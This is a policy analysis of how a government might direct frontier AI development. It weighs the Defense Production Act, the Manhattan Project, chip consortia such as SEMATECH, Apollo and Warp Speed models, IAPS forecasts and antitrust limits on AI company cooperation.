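In Epoch AI's 2030 forecast, power looked like the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing. Berg and Ho think a government could overcome the power limit. They estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and building enough for the project might cost only about $8 billion.

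The 7.4-gigawatt estimate may be too low. At the stated wattage for a server with eight H100s, 27 million H100s would draw about 34 gigawatts. The lower estimate assumes that newer chips do more work per watt, which is reasonable. It also assumes 40% utilisation, but a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power. If the true need is two or three times the estimate, the gas plants planned for 2027 would not cover it.

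The Defense Production Act is the government's main tool for getting its orders filled ahead of other customers'. The Act is a bundle of separate powers, some of the strongest of which have expired, though people often speak as if the president could "invoke the DPA" and get whatever he wants.

| Part of the Act | What the president can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, priorities | Put government orders ahead of a supplier's other orders | Companies can usually refuse orders for things they do not supply |
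| Title I, compelled contracts and allocation | Make a company accept a contract; direct where materials, services and facilities go | Largely untested; almost no use of allocation since the Korean War |
| Title III | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand supply | Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for one shortfall ordinarily need an act of Congress |
| Title VII | Collect information; make voluntary agreements with companies | No power to direct a company's work |
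| Title II (requisition) and Title IV (prices and wages) | Nothing now | Congress let both expire in 1953 |

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the conditions for Title I. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips would probably meet these conditions. Model weights seem less likely to, since anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing.

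The government can no longer requisition property under the Defense Production Act. That power was in Title II, which Congress did not renew in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense explains. Berg and Ho overlook this when they suggest in their notes that the government could use the Act to requisition nearby power stations for a data centre. An official might get a similar result by allocating a station's electricity under Title I, but would face a lawsuit over a power that the courts have hardly examined.

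In February 2026 the Pentagon nearly tested how far Title I of the Defense Production Act applies to AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a Friday deadline and threatened to use the Act if the company still refused. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the government has well-established authority to demand priority access to the product other customers get. Demanding Claude without the contractual restrictions would be a closer call, because the government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that it sold no such product to anyone.

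The government's legal case would be weakest if it demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety training. A retrained model looks a lot like a new product, and the Defense Production Act doesn't clearly authorize the government to order one. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused one of the FBI's requests, although the FBI was relying on a law that gave it a weaker legal basis than the Act would.

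The courts never had to decide, because by the end of the week, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to a government-wide ban on Anthropic and a formal designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had noted that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour, but it seems not to have done so.

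This is awkward for anyone who wants to base a state-directed project on the Act. Such a project would order a company to train a new model to the government's specification, which is much closer to forced retraining than to having the government's orders filled first.

The Act is also an unreliable basis for a project that lasts years. It lapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's client note, explains that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress renewed it. The current extension is part of a stopgap funding measure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 would extend the Act for five years but let presidents use the priority power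 only during a declared national emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency.

Title III, which offers money instead of orders, is already helping to build the grid. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia, after President Trump declared transformers and power lines essential to national defence. But the money comes from a $1 billion fund that also pays for coal plants and a gas pipeline. Berg and Ho estimate that the power stations for one national training run would cost eight times as much as the whole fund.

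State control of the scarce input is among the features that transfer best. The US government has a good legal basis for putting its chip orders ahead of other customers' orders. But it cannot simply take the chips or the power stations, and its priority orders would bind Nvidia but not the factories in Taiwan that make Nvidia's chips.

### Who would need the government's money?

DuPont built Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. This arrangement suited DuPont because it wanted no profit from weapons and could not have risked its own capital on plutonium, but both reasons seem to apply only weakly to AI companies.

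The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. Berg and Ho calculate that the same share of 2025 GDP was about $122 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the amounts that the four largest technology companies in AI said in October they would spend on data centres and other long-lived assets during 2026.

| Spender | One year's spending | Multiple of the bomb project's share |
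|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share, at 2025 GDP | $122 billion | 1 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 1.1–1.2 |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 1.4 |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 1.6–1.7 |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 1.8 |
| All four companies | $720–740 billion | about 6 |

Each of the four companies is spending more than the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, in under eight weeks they would spend as much as the project did in its most expensive year. To match them, the government would need to spend about 2.4% of GDP.

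This comparison somewhat overstates the companies' AI spending as a share of the economy, because their capital spending also pays for warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centres abroad, and the economy has grown a little since 2025. But if only half of the total went on AI, that half would still be three times the Manhattan Project's share of the economy, and one and a half times the yearly budget in Berg and Ho's first calculation. Four American companies are already spending on the scale of a national project, though separately and with customers to serve.

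Contracting would transfer to frontier AI, but DuPont's cost-only terms almost certainly would not. The government cannot expect to gain control by funding work that nobody else would fund, because AI companies are raising the money and building the plant themselves. Under cost-only contracts, they would also have to give up the profit on what may be their most valuable product. Companies might accept ordinary defence contracts with a normal profit, as Aschenbrenner expects. They might also trade some control for things that only a government can give. The Cairo Review lists their needs as chips, power, building permits, government contracts and access to foreign markets.

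Frontier AI also lacks a single buyer. DuPont had no customer for plutonium other than the government. AI companies sell to businesses and consumers around the world, which is a large part of why Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms. To become the only buyer, the government would have to forbid sales that already fund the next model.

Aschenbrenner replies that military and civilian versions of a technology can coexist. Boeing developed the B-29 bomber for the army, in a programme that cost more than the atomic bomb, and later used what it had learned from its bombers to build the 707 airliner. Today it sells stealth aircraft only to the government and airliners to anyone. He expects companies to pursue civilian uses of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, once an initial period of danger has passed. But Boeing's military aircraft came first, whereas civilian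 AI is already on sale, so the government would be asking companies to withdraw or hold back something that customers depend on. The government could become the only buyer of one especially dangerous model, but it is unlikely to become the only buyer of frontier AI.

### Would the researchers move?

Aschenbrenner's project needs only a few hundred people, fewer than worked at Los Alamos. Laye adds that nearly all the leading research teams trace back to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so recruiters would know where to look. But Aschenbrenner expects recruits to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside rooms built for classified material and less freedom to leave.

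The government could not order researchers to accept this under the Defense Production Act, which expressly excludes employment contracts from its priority power. It would have to persuade them. The Second World War helped Oppenheimer persuade physicists, but Groves still had to promise them a civilian laboratory. Today's researchers can resign and join a competitor or move abroad, and some might refuse on principle. The Cairo Review names an employee revolt against defence work as one of the things that could push the US government towards compulsion, which would be unlikely to improve morale. It also doubts that China could take over its best laboratories without losing researchers and slowing their work, although the Chinese government has far more power over companies than the US government has.

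Whether this feature transfers depends on events. Many researchers might volunteer after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do, or after proof that a rival had stolen an American model, but probably few would in an ordinary year. The problem may also shrink as AI does more of the research. Aschenbrenner thinks that by the time of superintelligence, AI will have automated most jobs at the laboratories.

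### Is the bomb the right comparison at all?

Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. One difference she describes is that a nuclear weapon does harm when a leader orders a launch, whereas an AI model does most of its harm after a company has released it and people have found malicious uses for it. A project that builds and guards a single product, as the Manhattan Project did, would therefore control the danger from AI only if nobody released its model or a similar one.

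Gibbons does think the analogy is useful for showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, such as the head of an AI company. Her example is the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and she cites polling in which most Americans say they are uncomfortable with that. But a central state project would have the same problem if it moved the decision from a chief executive to a president.

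Another objection is that armed forces get most of their technology without a Manhattan Project. Tanks and missiles depend on steel, electricity and computing, and no government ran a secret national project to control any of these. Governments buy them like other customers and keep only the last few steps secret, such as the design of a bomber. If AI is like electricity, the army can buy a commercial model, add classified data and tools, and keep the result secret.

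This objection is persuasive to the extent that commercial models need a lot of work before they have military value, but some seem to need very little. The Cairo Review cites reports that in June 2026 the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for general release. In cyber operations, at least, a frontier model can be fairly close to a weapon when it leaves the laboratory. The same may not be true of logistics or intelligence analysis, where most of the value may lie in the army's own data.

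Adam Thierer opposes government control of AI in any form. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try and many fail. Officials who owned part of the industry would have to pick which firms and technical approaches to support. He would deal with AI's risks through broad taxes and general regulation. The Manhattan Project complicates this argument, because Groves succeeded largely by not choosing between approaches until he had to. But Groves had no thriving market to damage, whereas a merger of today's laboratories would end the competition that produced their models.

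### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

Some people who want a national effort would not use the Manhattan Project as its model. Chessen and Martell prefer the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian-led and produced technology with many other uses. They think a secret military project would destroy public trust in AI. They compare AI to nuclear power, which still suffers from its association with the bomb even though, by their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They also reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" that brings victory just by existing. In their view, the country that applies AI most widely will gain the most, so their programme would fund education, energy, safety research, shared data and help for small businesses as well as new kinds of AI.

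A frontier AI project would need funding on a similar scale. One estimate puts the Manhattan Project and Apollo each at about 0.4% of GDP a year. Berg and Ho put Apollo's peak at 0.8%, probably because they count all of NASA's budget.

The case for Apollo as a template omits a flaw. Apollo's goal, landing a man on the Moon and returning him by the end of the decade, was at least as clear as the bomb's, and NASA was the only customer for a Moon rocket. A programme to spread AI through the whole economy would borrow Apollo's openness and civilian leadership, but it would have neither a clear finish line nor a single customer, so it would fail both parts of the test for state direction.

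Laye proposes a model based on Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 American programme that paid private companies to develop and make COVID-19 vaccines quickly. He reports that IAPS's forecasters and policy experts were sceptical of direct government management because AI talent is dispersed and specialised and private companies are firmly in the lead. In his version, the government would define AIR-10, set the tests, coordinate compute, protect the laboratories from spies and fund a few long shots, while the companies did the work. He is "certain" that, with enough effort, this would produce AIR-10 within a year, but he gives no argument for the deadline.

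Warp Speed fits AI better in one respect, since it let companies keep their products. But it worked by removing a financial risk. The government promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, so companies could build factories early. AI companies are already building early with their own money. Warp Speed's reliance on vaccine trials, which have a clear result, may be more worth copying. A government could write an equally clear test for some AI ability and commit to paying the first company to pass it. For AGI, it would first have to define what counts as success.

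### Control by instalments

A government may never need to choose a template, because it can take control of AI through many partial measures while leaving the companies in private hands. Some authors call this soft nationalisation. Thierer uses the term for government shareholdings and profit-sharing, and counts Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a 50% public stake in large AI companies among current proposals for government ownership. The Cairo Review uses it for growing government control over the models themselves. This second meaning matters more here, because a shareholder doesn't necessarily decide what a company trains.

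An article in the Cairo Review predicts that this control will grow in stages. The government would first demand information, through reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then require permission for some activities, such as certain training runs or the release of weights. The third stage would involve classified development work, secure facilities, and government direction of some of the companies' computing capacity. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if all this failed or a crisis struck. According to the article, the first stage is partly complete in the United States, and the release disputes of 2026 are early signs of the second.

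A government would stop short of owning AI companies mostly because it can get what it wants without owning them. Officials care about cyberattacks, weapons and what reaches China, and they have little reason to run a company's chatbot or advertising business. A takeover would also be slow and expensive. The frontier laboratories are tied to some of the world's most valuable companies through cloud contracts, chip purchases and shared products, and The Cairo Review argues that nobody could quickly settle the questions a takeover would raise about compensation, liability, intellectual property, competition law and the constitution.

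Such predictions assume that politics stays roughly normal. If the president and Congress came to believe that superintelligence was a year away and might be uncontrollable, the legal and financial obstacles would look much smaller, as similar obstacles did in 1942. The Cairo Review allows for this and lists possible triggers, including a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

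Control imposed one measure at a time also lacks a central director like Groves. Each measure may belong to a different agency, and none requires that anyone know the state of every laboratory's work and be able to redirect it. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a decision together during a 2026 dispute over a model's release, an arrangement closer to the committees of 1940 than to the project of 1943.

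### The reply from supporters of a central project

Aschenbrenner calls himself a believer in the private sector, expects the US government to act late and clumsily, and isn't confident that a state project would handle the dangers competently. But he thinks the alternatives are worse. He doubts that private companies can protect their models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies. He also expects AI to become the most powerful weapon in the world, and thinks no chief executive should control it.

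His argument about speed of decision bears most directly on the Manhattan Project. He thinks regulation might be enough if AI advanced slowly, but he expects a period in which AI improves itself and the situation changes every week. Someone might have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months because the safety tests were ambiguous, while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the current model. Competing companies would struggle to agree on such a pause, since any one of them could gain by carrying on. He also wants the project to start early, because a merged laboratory with proper security would take a couple of years to build.

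The Manhattan Project's history gives some support to the idea that central command would transfer to frontier AI. In the plutonium crisis of 1944, it let the project quickly move people and resources from a failing approach to a better one. A national AI project could in principle move chips and people just as quickly, or stop every large training run in the country on the same day. Neither would require a defined end point or contractors who work at cost.

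But Groves's authority, like almost everything else about the project, served to make it go faster. Aschenbrenner wants a commander who would sometimes slow down, while the commissioners who proposed the Manhattan-style programme to Congress described it as a race. A commander with orders to win a race might never use the power to pause. That power also does not strictly require a merger, since separate companies could give it to a joint body under rules that bind them all.

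## How does an exclusive consortium work?

An exclusive consortium puts a few selected companies under a joint body. For frontier AI, the members would contribute researchers, money and, above all, compute. Each would receive part of the results, which might be the model weights, the methods used to produce them or only the right to use the finished model.

The consortium's agreement must specify what each member pays, who sets the research agenda, how long outsiders must wait for results, what members may still do on their own and how a member can leave. The government influences the consortium by choosing its members, paying part of the bill and writing vetoes into the rules. The state directs development only if officials can start and stop it and receive a copy of the model. The two best-known precedents, both for computer chips, gave governments far less control than that, so they are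 useful mainly as evidence on whether rivals can do research together.

### Two chip consortia

Japan's VLSI (very-large-scale integration) project ran from 1976 to 1980. Very-large-scale integration means packing huge numbers of transistors onto one chip. The trade ministry, MITI, worried that IBM's next computers would outperform Japanese ones, so it brought together five computer makers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The project cost a little over 70 billion yen. The government lent about 40% of this, and the companies had to repay the loans only if the results made a profit.

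About a hundred researchers from the five companies and a government laboratory worked together at one site on technology that every chipmaker would need, such as machines that draw circuits with beams of electrons. The companies did most of the work, including anything close to a product, in their own laboratories. The project produced about 1,000 patents, and Japanese chipmakers took a much larger share of the world market in the early 1980s. But they were also investing heavily on their own, so the timing does not prove that the project caused their success.

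The US responded with SEMATECH, which 14 chipmakers formed with the government in 1987. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes its rules. The Defense Department's research agency paid just under half of the annual budget of roughly $200 million. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so a company with sales of $50 million paid 2% and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the fee or spare their best engineers for a year. Only US-owned companies could join, and SEMATECH turned down Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988.

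Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, for between 6 and 30 months, and several executives thought that personal contact spread the technology best. The staff worked on manufacturing methods, such as shrinking the lines of a circuit from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. SEMATECH did not design, produce or sell chips, and members were free to do any research they liked on their own.

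This division of labour would be hard to copy in AI. Chipmaking tools are separate from the chips, so rivals could share tools and still compete on their own designs. A joint training run produces the model itself, and every member that receives the weights has the same product to sell. An AI consortium could, like SEMATECH, leave products to its members and work only on security, safety tests or training methods, but then the government would not get a model.

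SEMATECH became less exclusive over time. At first, equipment makers that developed machines with its help had to wait a year before selling them to non-members, and only members could license its knowledge for the first two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected fiercely. SEMATECH suspended the waiting period in late 1991 and dropped the licensing rule too, leaving members with an option to get new machines six to nine months early.

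SEMATECH had also shifted its spending toward equipment makers. In 1991 it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with them, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had drifted from developing processes for advanced chips to handing out grants.

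### Did SEMATECH work?

Most members were satisfied. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million in return for about $17 million a year, and the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, judged the consortium favourably in 1992. American chipmakers also recovered from their slump. But around the same time the dollar fell, a trade agreement weakened Japanese competition, and the market moved from memory chips towards microprocessors.

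Irwin and Klenow looked at the members' research spending, which is easier to measure. If SEMATECH worked by committing firms to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, members should have spent more, though by no more than $100 million a year. If it worked by keeping firms from duplicating each other's experiments, they should have spent less.

Irwin and Klenow's data covered 71 American chip firms between 1970 and 1993, including six SEMATECH members. After controlling for firm age, lasting differences between firms and industry cycles, they found that membership reduced research spending by between 1 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points, which they took as typical, comes to about $300 million a year on the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, or 9% of the research spending in their sample.

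Researchers concluded that SEMATECH mainly helped firms avoid duplicating research, and the arithmetic makes this plausible. With 14 equal members and a government that matches their contributions, each dollar a firm pays in buys $28 of joint research. The firm saves money even if a dollar of that research is worth only four cents of what the firm spends on its own. A small, closed group gains much less from sharing costs. In a consortium of three AI laboratories with no subsidy, each dollar would buy only $3 of joint research, so that research would have to be worth at least a third as much per dollar as a member's own.

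If SEMATECH worked this way, the case for the subsidy is weak, because companies that save money by sharing research have a reason to do it without public help. However, the estimate is limited because it covers fewer than half the members, it would miss any effect on non-members, and firms chose for themselves whether to join. *SEMATECH Revisited*, in a 2003 National Academies volume, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. "Marginally" seems too harsh, since seven of the eight estimates are more than two and a half standard errors from zero.

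A bigger problem is that the members might have spent less either because they got the same knowledge for less money or because they did less research. Productivity figures might have shown which, but they varied too much from year to year.

### When does joint research exceed separate research?

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents a simple model of when companies do more research if they plan it together than if they plan it separately. The model was intended for projects such as VLSI, whose members shared research but remained rivals in the market.

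Two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. A firm's research cuts its own unit cost by x, and a fraction β of that cut, the spillover, reaches its rival for free. Research gets more expensive the more a firm does. If each firm chooses for itself, its research is

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the two choose their research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete in sales, it is

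x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Here a is the price at which nobody would buy, A is the unit cost before any research, b is how fast the price falls as output rises, and γ is how fast research costs rise. The formulas differ only in two places, where the one for joint research has (1 + β) instead of (2 − β). Joint research is therefore greater when 1 + β exceeds 2 − β, or when β is above one half.

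A firm's research affects its rival in two ways. It lowers the rival's costs through the spillover, but it also makes the firm a tougher competitor. When the spillover is below one half, the competitive harm outweighs the benefit to the rival, so firms that care about their combined profit agree to do less research. When it is above one half, the benefit is greater and they agree to do more.

For a worked example, suppose that a is $200, A is $100, b is 1 and γ is 2.

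| Spillover (β) | Who decides on research | Cost cut from each firm's own research | Unit cost afterwards | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Each firm separately | $26.3 | $68.4 | $112.3 |
| 0.2 | Both firms jointly | $15.9 | $81.0 | $120.6 |
| 0.8 | Each firm separately | $17.5 | $68.4 | $112.3 |
| 0.8 | Both firms jointly | $31.3 | $43.8 | $95.8 |

Cooperation reduces research by 40% and raises prices when the spillover is 0.2, but increases research by 78% and lowers prices when it is 0.8. If the firms also coordinated their sales at a spillover of 0.8, they would do even more research, but the price would rise to $116, higher than if they did not cooperate at all. So the model supports a research consortium whose members still compete, but gives much less support to merging the laboratories into one seller.

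### Which spillover fits AI laboratories?

The answer depends on what the laboratories would share. In a correction published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) say that generic early research spills over more than applied development, and that results pass more easily between firms with similar products. General ideas about how to train a model fit this description well. Chatbots from different companies are quite similar, and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. For this kind of research, β could well be above one half.

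Less knowledge probably spills over to rivals from the engineering of a particular frontier model, such as the mixture of training data or the fixes for failures during a long run. Companies keep these details secret, and a rival cannot easily work them out from the finished product. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns, but expected sharing safety research to become more important. A published safety method may be nearly as useful to a rival as to the company that invented it. By this reasoning, joint work would raise total research most clearly in safety and basic science, and least clearly in the frontier training runs a government would most want to direct.

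But a consortium can change the spillover between its own members. The 1990 correction notes that β could reach 1 if members integrated their laboratories. In the example above, if two firms with a spillover of 0.2 joined and shared everything, each would do enough research to cut its costs by $40, compared with $26.3 if they worked separately. An AI consortium could therefore be worse for research than no consortium if its members set research budgets jointly but guarded their secrets, and much better if they pooled everything.

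D'Aspremont and Jacquemin acknowledge that their model leaves out a great deal. Research in it only makes an existing product cheaper to produce, so there is no race to a breakthrough and no danger from reaching one. A government worried about safety might welcome a fall in research on AI capabilities. Firms in the model also do all their research either separately or jointly, whereas SEMATECH's members kept most of theirs in their own laboratories. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* extends the model to firms that do both at once. With two firms, joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, and its share rises with spillovers. In a mixed arrangement like this, members of an AI consortium would keep training rival models in their own laboratories, which a government that wanted to control frontier AI might not allow.

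### How likely is a government-led consortium?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on an IAPS workshop. The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were experts on US AI policy with experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of AI companies.

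The participants met online for three hours. Each gave a private forecast with reasons, then saw the others' forecasts under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and forecast again. This method, called the IDEA protocol, doesn't require the group to agree. IAPS reported the average of the final answers.

The participants assumed that AIR-10, an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. They then estimated the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire it. The average estimate was 34%. Policy experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%. The participants also split this probability among five forms of project.

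| Form of project | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government need not pick one winner | Companies' rivalries make joint work difficult |
| Single willing contractor | 9% | Companies already want to build AIR-10 | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | It could hire staff if the state banned private AGI research | It would start far behind in compute and talent |
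| Company nationalised partway | 4% | A sudden disaster might demand quick action | The public and lobbyists would probably object |
| Company under legal compulsion | 3% | A military adversary might pull ahead | Companies need no compelling to build AIR-10 |

The consortium is the most likely form partly because IAPS defines it broadly, as two participants pointed out. The definition covers any government-led project with two or more laboratories, and IAPS cites the Manhattan Project as an example. The 14% probability also includes consortia open to every American laboratory, so the probability of an exclusive consortium must be lower.

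One participant also favoured this form because a consortium might need only coordination, so Congress would not have to approve enormous spending. But two doubted that the current administration would want to organise a large public-private project, and one thought a consortium would be especially hard to set up if AIR-10 came soon.

The arguments for a government-led project of any form were mostly about national security, especially if China seemed close to catching up. Four participants replied that the government would rather support private companies than replace them, and four said that AIR-10 might arrive before the government acted. Three thought the government would acquire a system after a company had built it, which would not count as government-led. If there were a government-led project, the group gave a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control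 it.

The historical data pointed to a higher probability. IAPS had collected 35 American innovations in five overlapping groups and calculated how often the government led in each group: 78% for megaprojects, 63% for ambitious science and engineering, 57% for technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% for general-purpose technologies and 23% for past AI developments. With equal weight on each group, IAPS's statistical tool gave a probability of 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts slightly after seeing the data.

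They were probably right to discount the megaprojects. Governments tend to lead very expensive projects because they have more money than any company, but in AI the largest companies already spend on the scale of a national project. Past AI developments seem a closer match, though most were too small for any government to care about.

The forecasts are also very uncertain, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61% for the overall question. IAPS defined the interval as the range in which a perfectly rational and informed forecaster's answer would probably fall, so participants thought better information might change their minds completely. Talking to each other changed their forecasts little, and their first forecasts closely predicted their final ones, with an R² of 0.9. The 34% is best read as evidence that informed people consider a government-led project a serious possibility but don't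 expect one.

### Choosing the members

Four participants expected the government to prefer a consortium because it would not have to pick a winner. The government would still have to decide which companies to admit, however, and membership would matter more than it did in SEMATECH. A chipmaker outside SEMATECH could soon buy the same machines as everyone else, but an AI company just outside an exclusive consortium would face rivals with pooled chips and a shared model that it could not buy.

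SEMATECH's nationality rule was easy to apply, but a company's ownership is a poor guide to whether it is worth including in an AI consortium. A threshold based on compute would favour the companies with the most chips, and one based on performance would need revising every few months. Members would also have a reason to resist any revision that let in a competitor.

Excluded companies are likely to see an exclusive consortium as a cartel. When the largest AI companies asked for permission to coordinate on safety in September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accused them of wanting to dictate the rules for everyone else and used the phrase "a cartel by another name" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

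### What does competition law allow?

American competition law is fairly lenient towards joint research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, passed three years before SEMATECH began, requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. A venture that has notified the authorities is liable only for actual damages, instead of the usual triple amount. Competitors that jointly developed a new training method could probably rely on the Act.

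Agreements to slow AI development are much riskier legally. Yildirim reports that some legal experts think an industry-wide pause could count as an "output restriction", which the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids. Felstead (2026) gave a similar warning in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. A private consortium would therefore face the least legal risk when it sped up AI development.

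The companies disagree about whether they need new law. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to enable safety cooperation through a standards body or waivers. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, did not expect to need a waiver, noting that airlines are already allowed to share sensitive safety information. Both could be right, because they were partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Sharing test results resembles what airlines do, but agreeing to delay a product does not.

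Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July that would exempt some safety coordination from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since each could protect them from new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration took the same position. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors were still debating in mid-November whether existing law was enough.

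A government-led consortium has a legal route that a private pact lacks. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that carry out a "voluntary agreement" sponsored by the government can use that fact as a defence against antitrust claims. But the attorney general must first find, after consulting the FTC chairman, that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the same purpose. Ferguson would therefore have a say, but the attorney general, Todd Blanche, would decide. Yildirim reported in September that Blanche did not want to prejudge the companies' request.

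### Can rivals work together?

Two workshop participants cited rivalry between companies as a reason to doubt that a consortium would work, and events in 2026 support them. Lehane revealed in mid-September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks. Nine days later, Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that a deal between the two companies to test each other's models had collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Pooling compute and training secrets would require far more trust than testing a rival's model. A government could help by holding sensitive material itself, so that no company had to hand it to a competitor.

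Ending the rivalry might also slow development. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that generative AI might not have taken off so quickly without the contest between the two companies. A consortium that included both would avoid duplicated effort, but it would lose some of the pressure that made each work fast.

OpenAI offered a way out of this problem in its 2018 Charter, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for assistance would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise became known as the "merge and assist" clause, though the Charter does not mention a merger. One workshop participant counted the clause as a reason to expect a consortium.

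The pledge's status is now unclear. In April, Altman (2026) set out new principles for the company in *Our principles* without repeating the pledge. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. But OpenAI had not openly withdrawn the pledge by late June, when the Charter containing it was still on the company's website.

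OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with another project and assist it is too weak a basis for a plan. OpenAI would decide whether the other project was safe enough and close enough to success, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. Competition authorities also investigate the kind of agreement in which one of two leading competitors promises to stop competing.

### Hold-outs

A government that only wants to buy AI can turn to another supplier if one company refuses. Desmarais recounts that when Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI signed its own deal with the department on the 28th. Some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest.

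In a consortium, a hold-out is harder to replace. It keeps its chips, staff and models, and it can recruit researchers who dislike the joint project. It also benefits from some of the members' spillovers without contributing to the project. Members can tolerate this if they mainly want to share costs or move faster. If they want to pause, one capable hold-out may be enough to defeat the plan, because it can catch up or pull further ahead while they wait.

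Members can also become hold-outs by leaving. SEMATECH let any company leave after giving two years' notice. Few AI companies would accept such a long commitment, because a two-year-old model is far behind the frontier. But with a short notice period, a member could join, collect the weights and leave.

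## How does an inclusive consortium work?

An inclusive consortium tries to avoid hold-outs by making joining more attractive than competing. Members' voting power usually depends on how much they contribute, and outsiders sometimes get benefits in return for promising not to build a rival model.

Designers of such projects for AI mostly borrow from two older organisations, CERN and Intelsat, which were open in different ways.

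### CERN and Intelsat

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, and it now has about 25 members. Members pay according to their national income, so Germany pays far more than Greece, but each has one vote on the council that governs the laboratory. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, so physicists in countries that pay nothing can read them too. But a new state can become a member only if the existing members agree unanimously.

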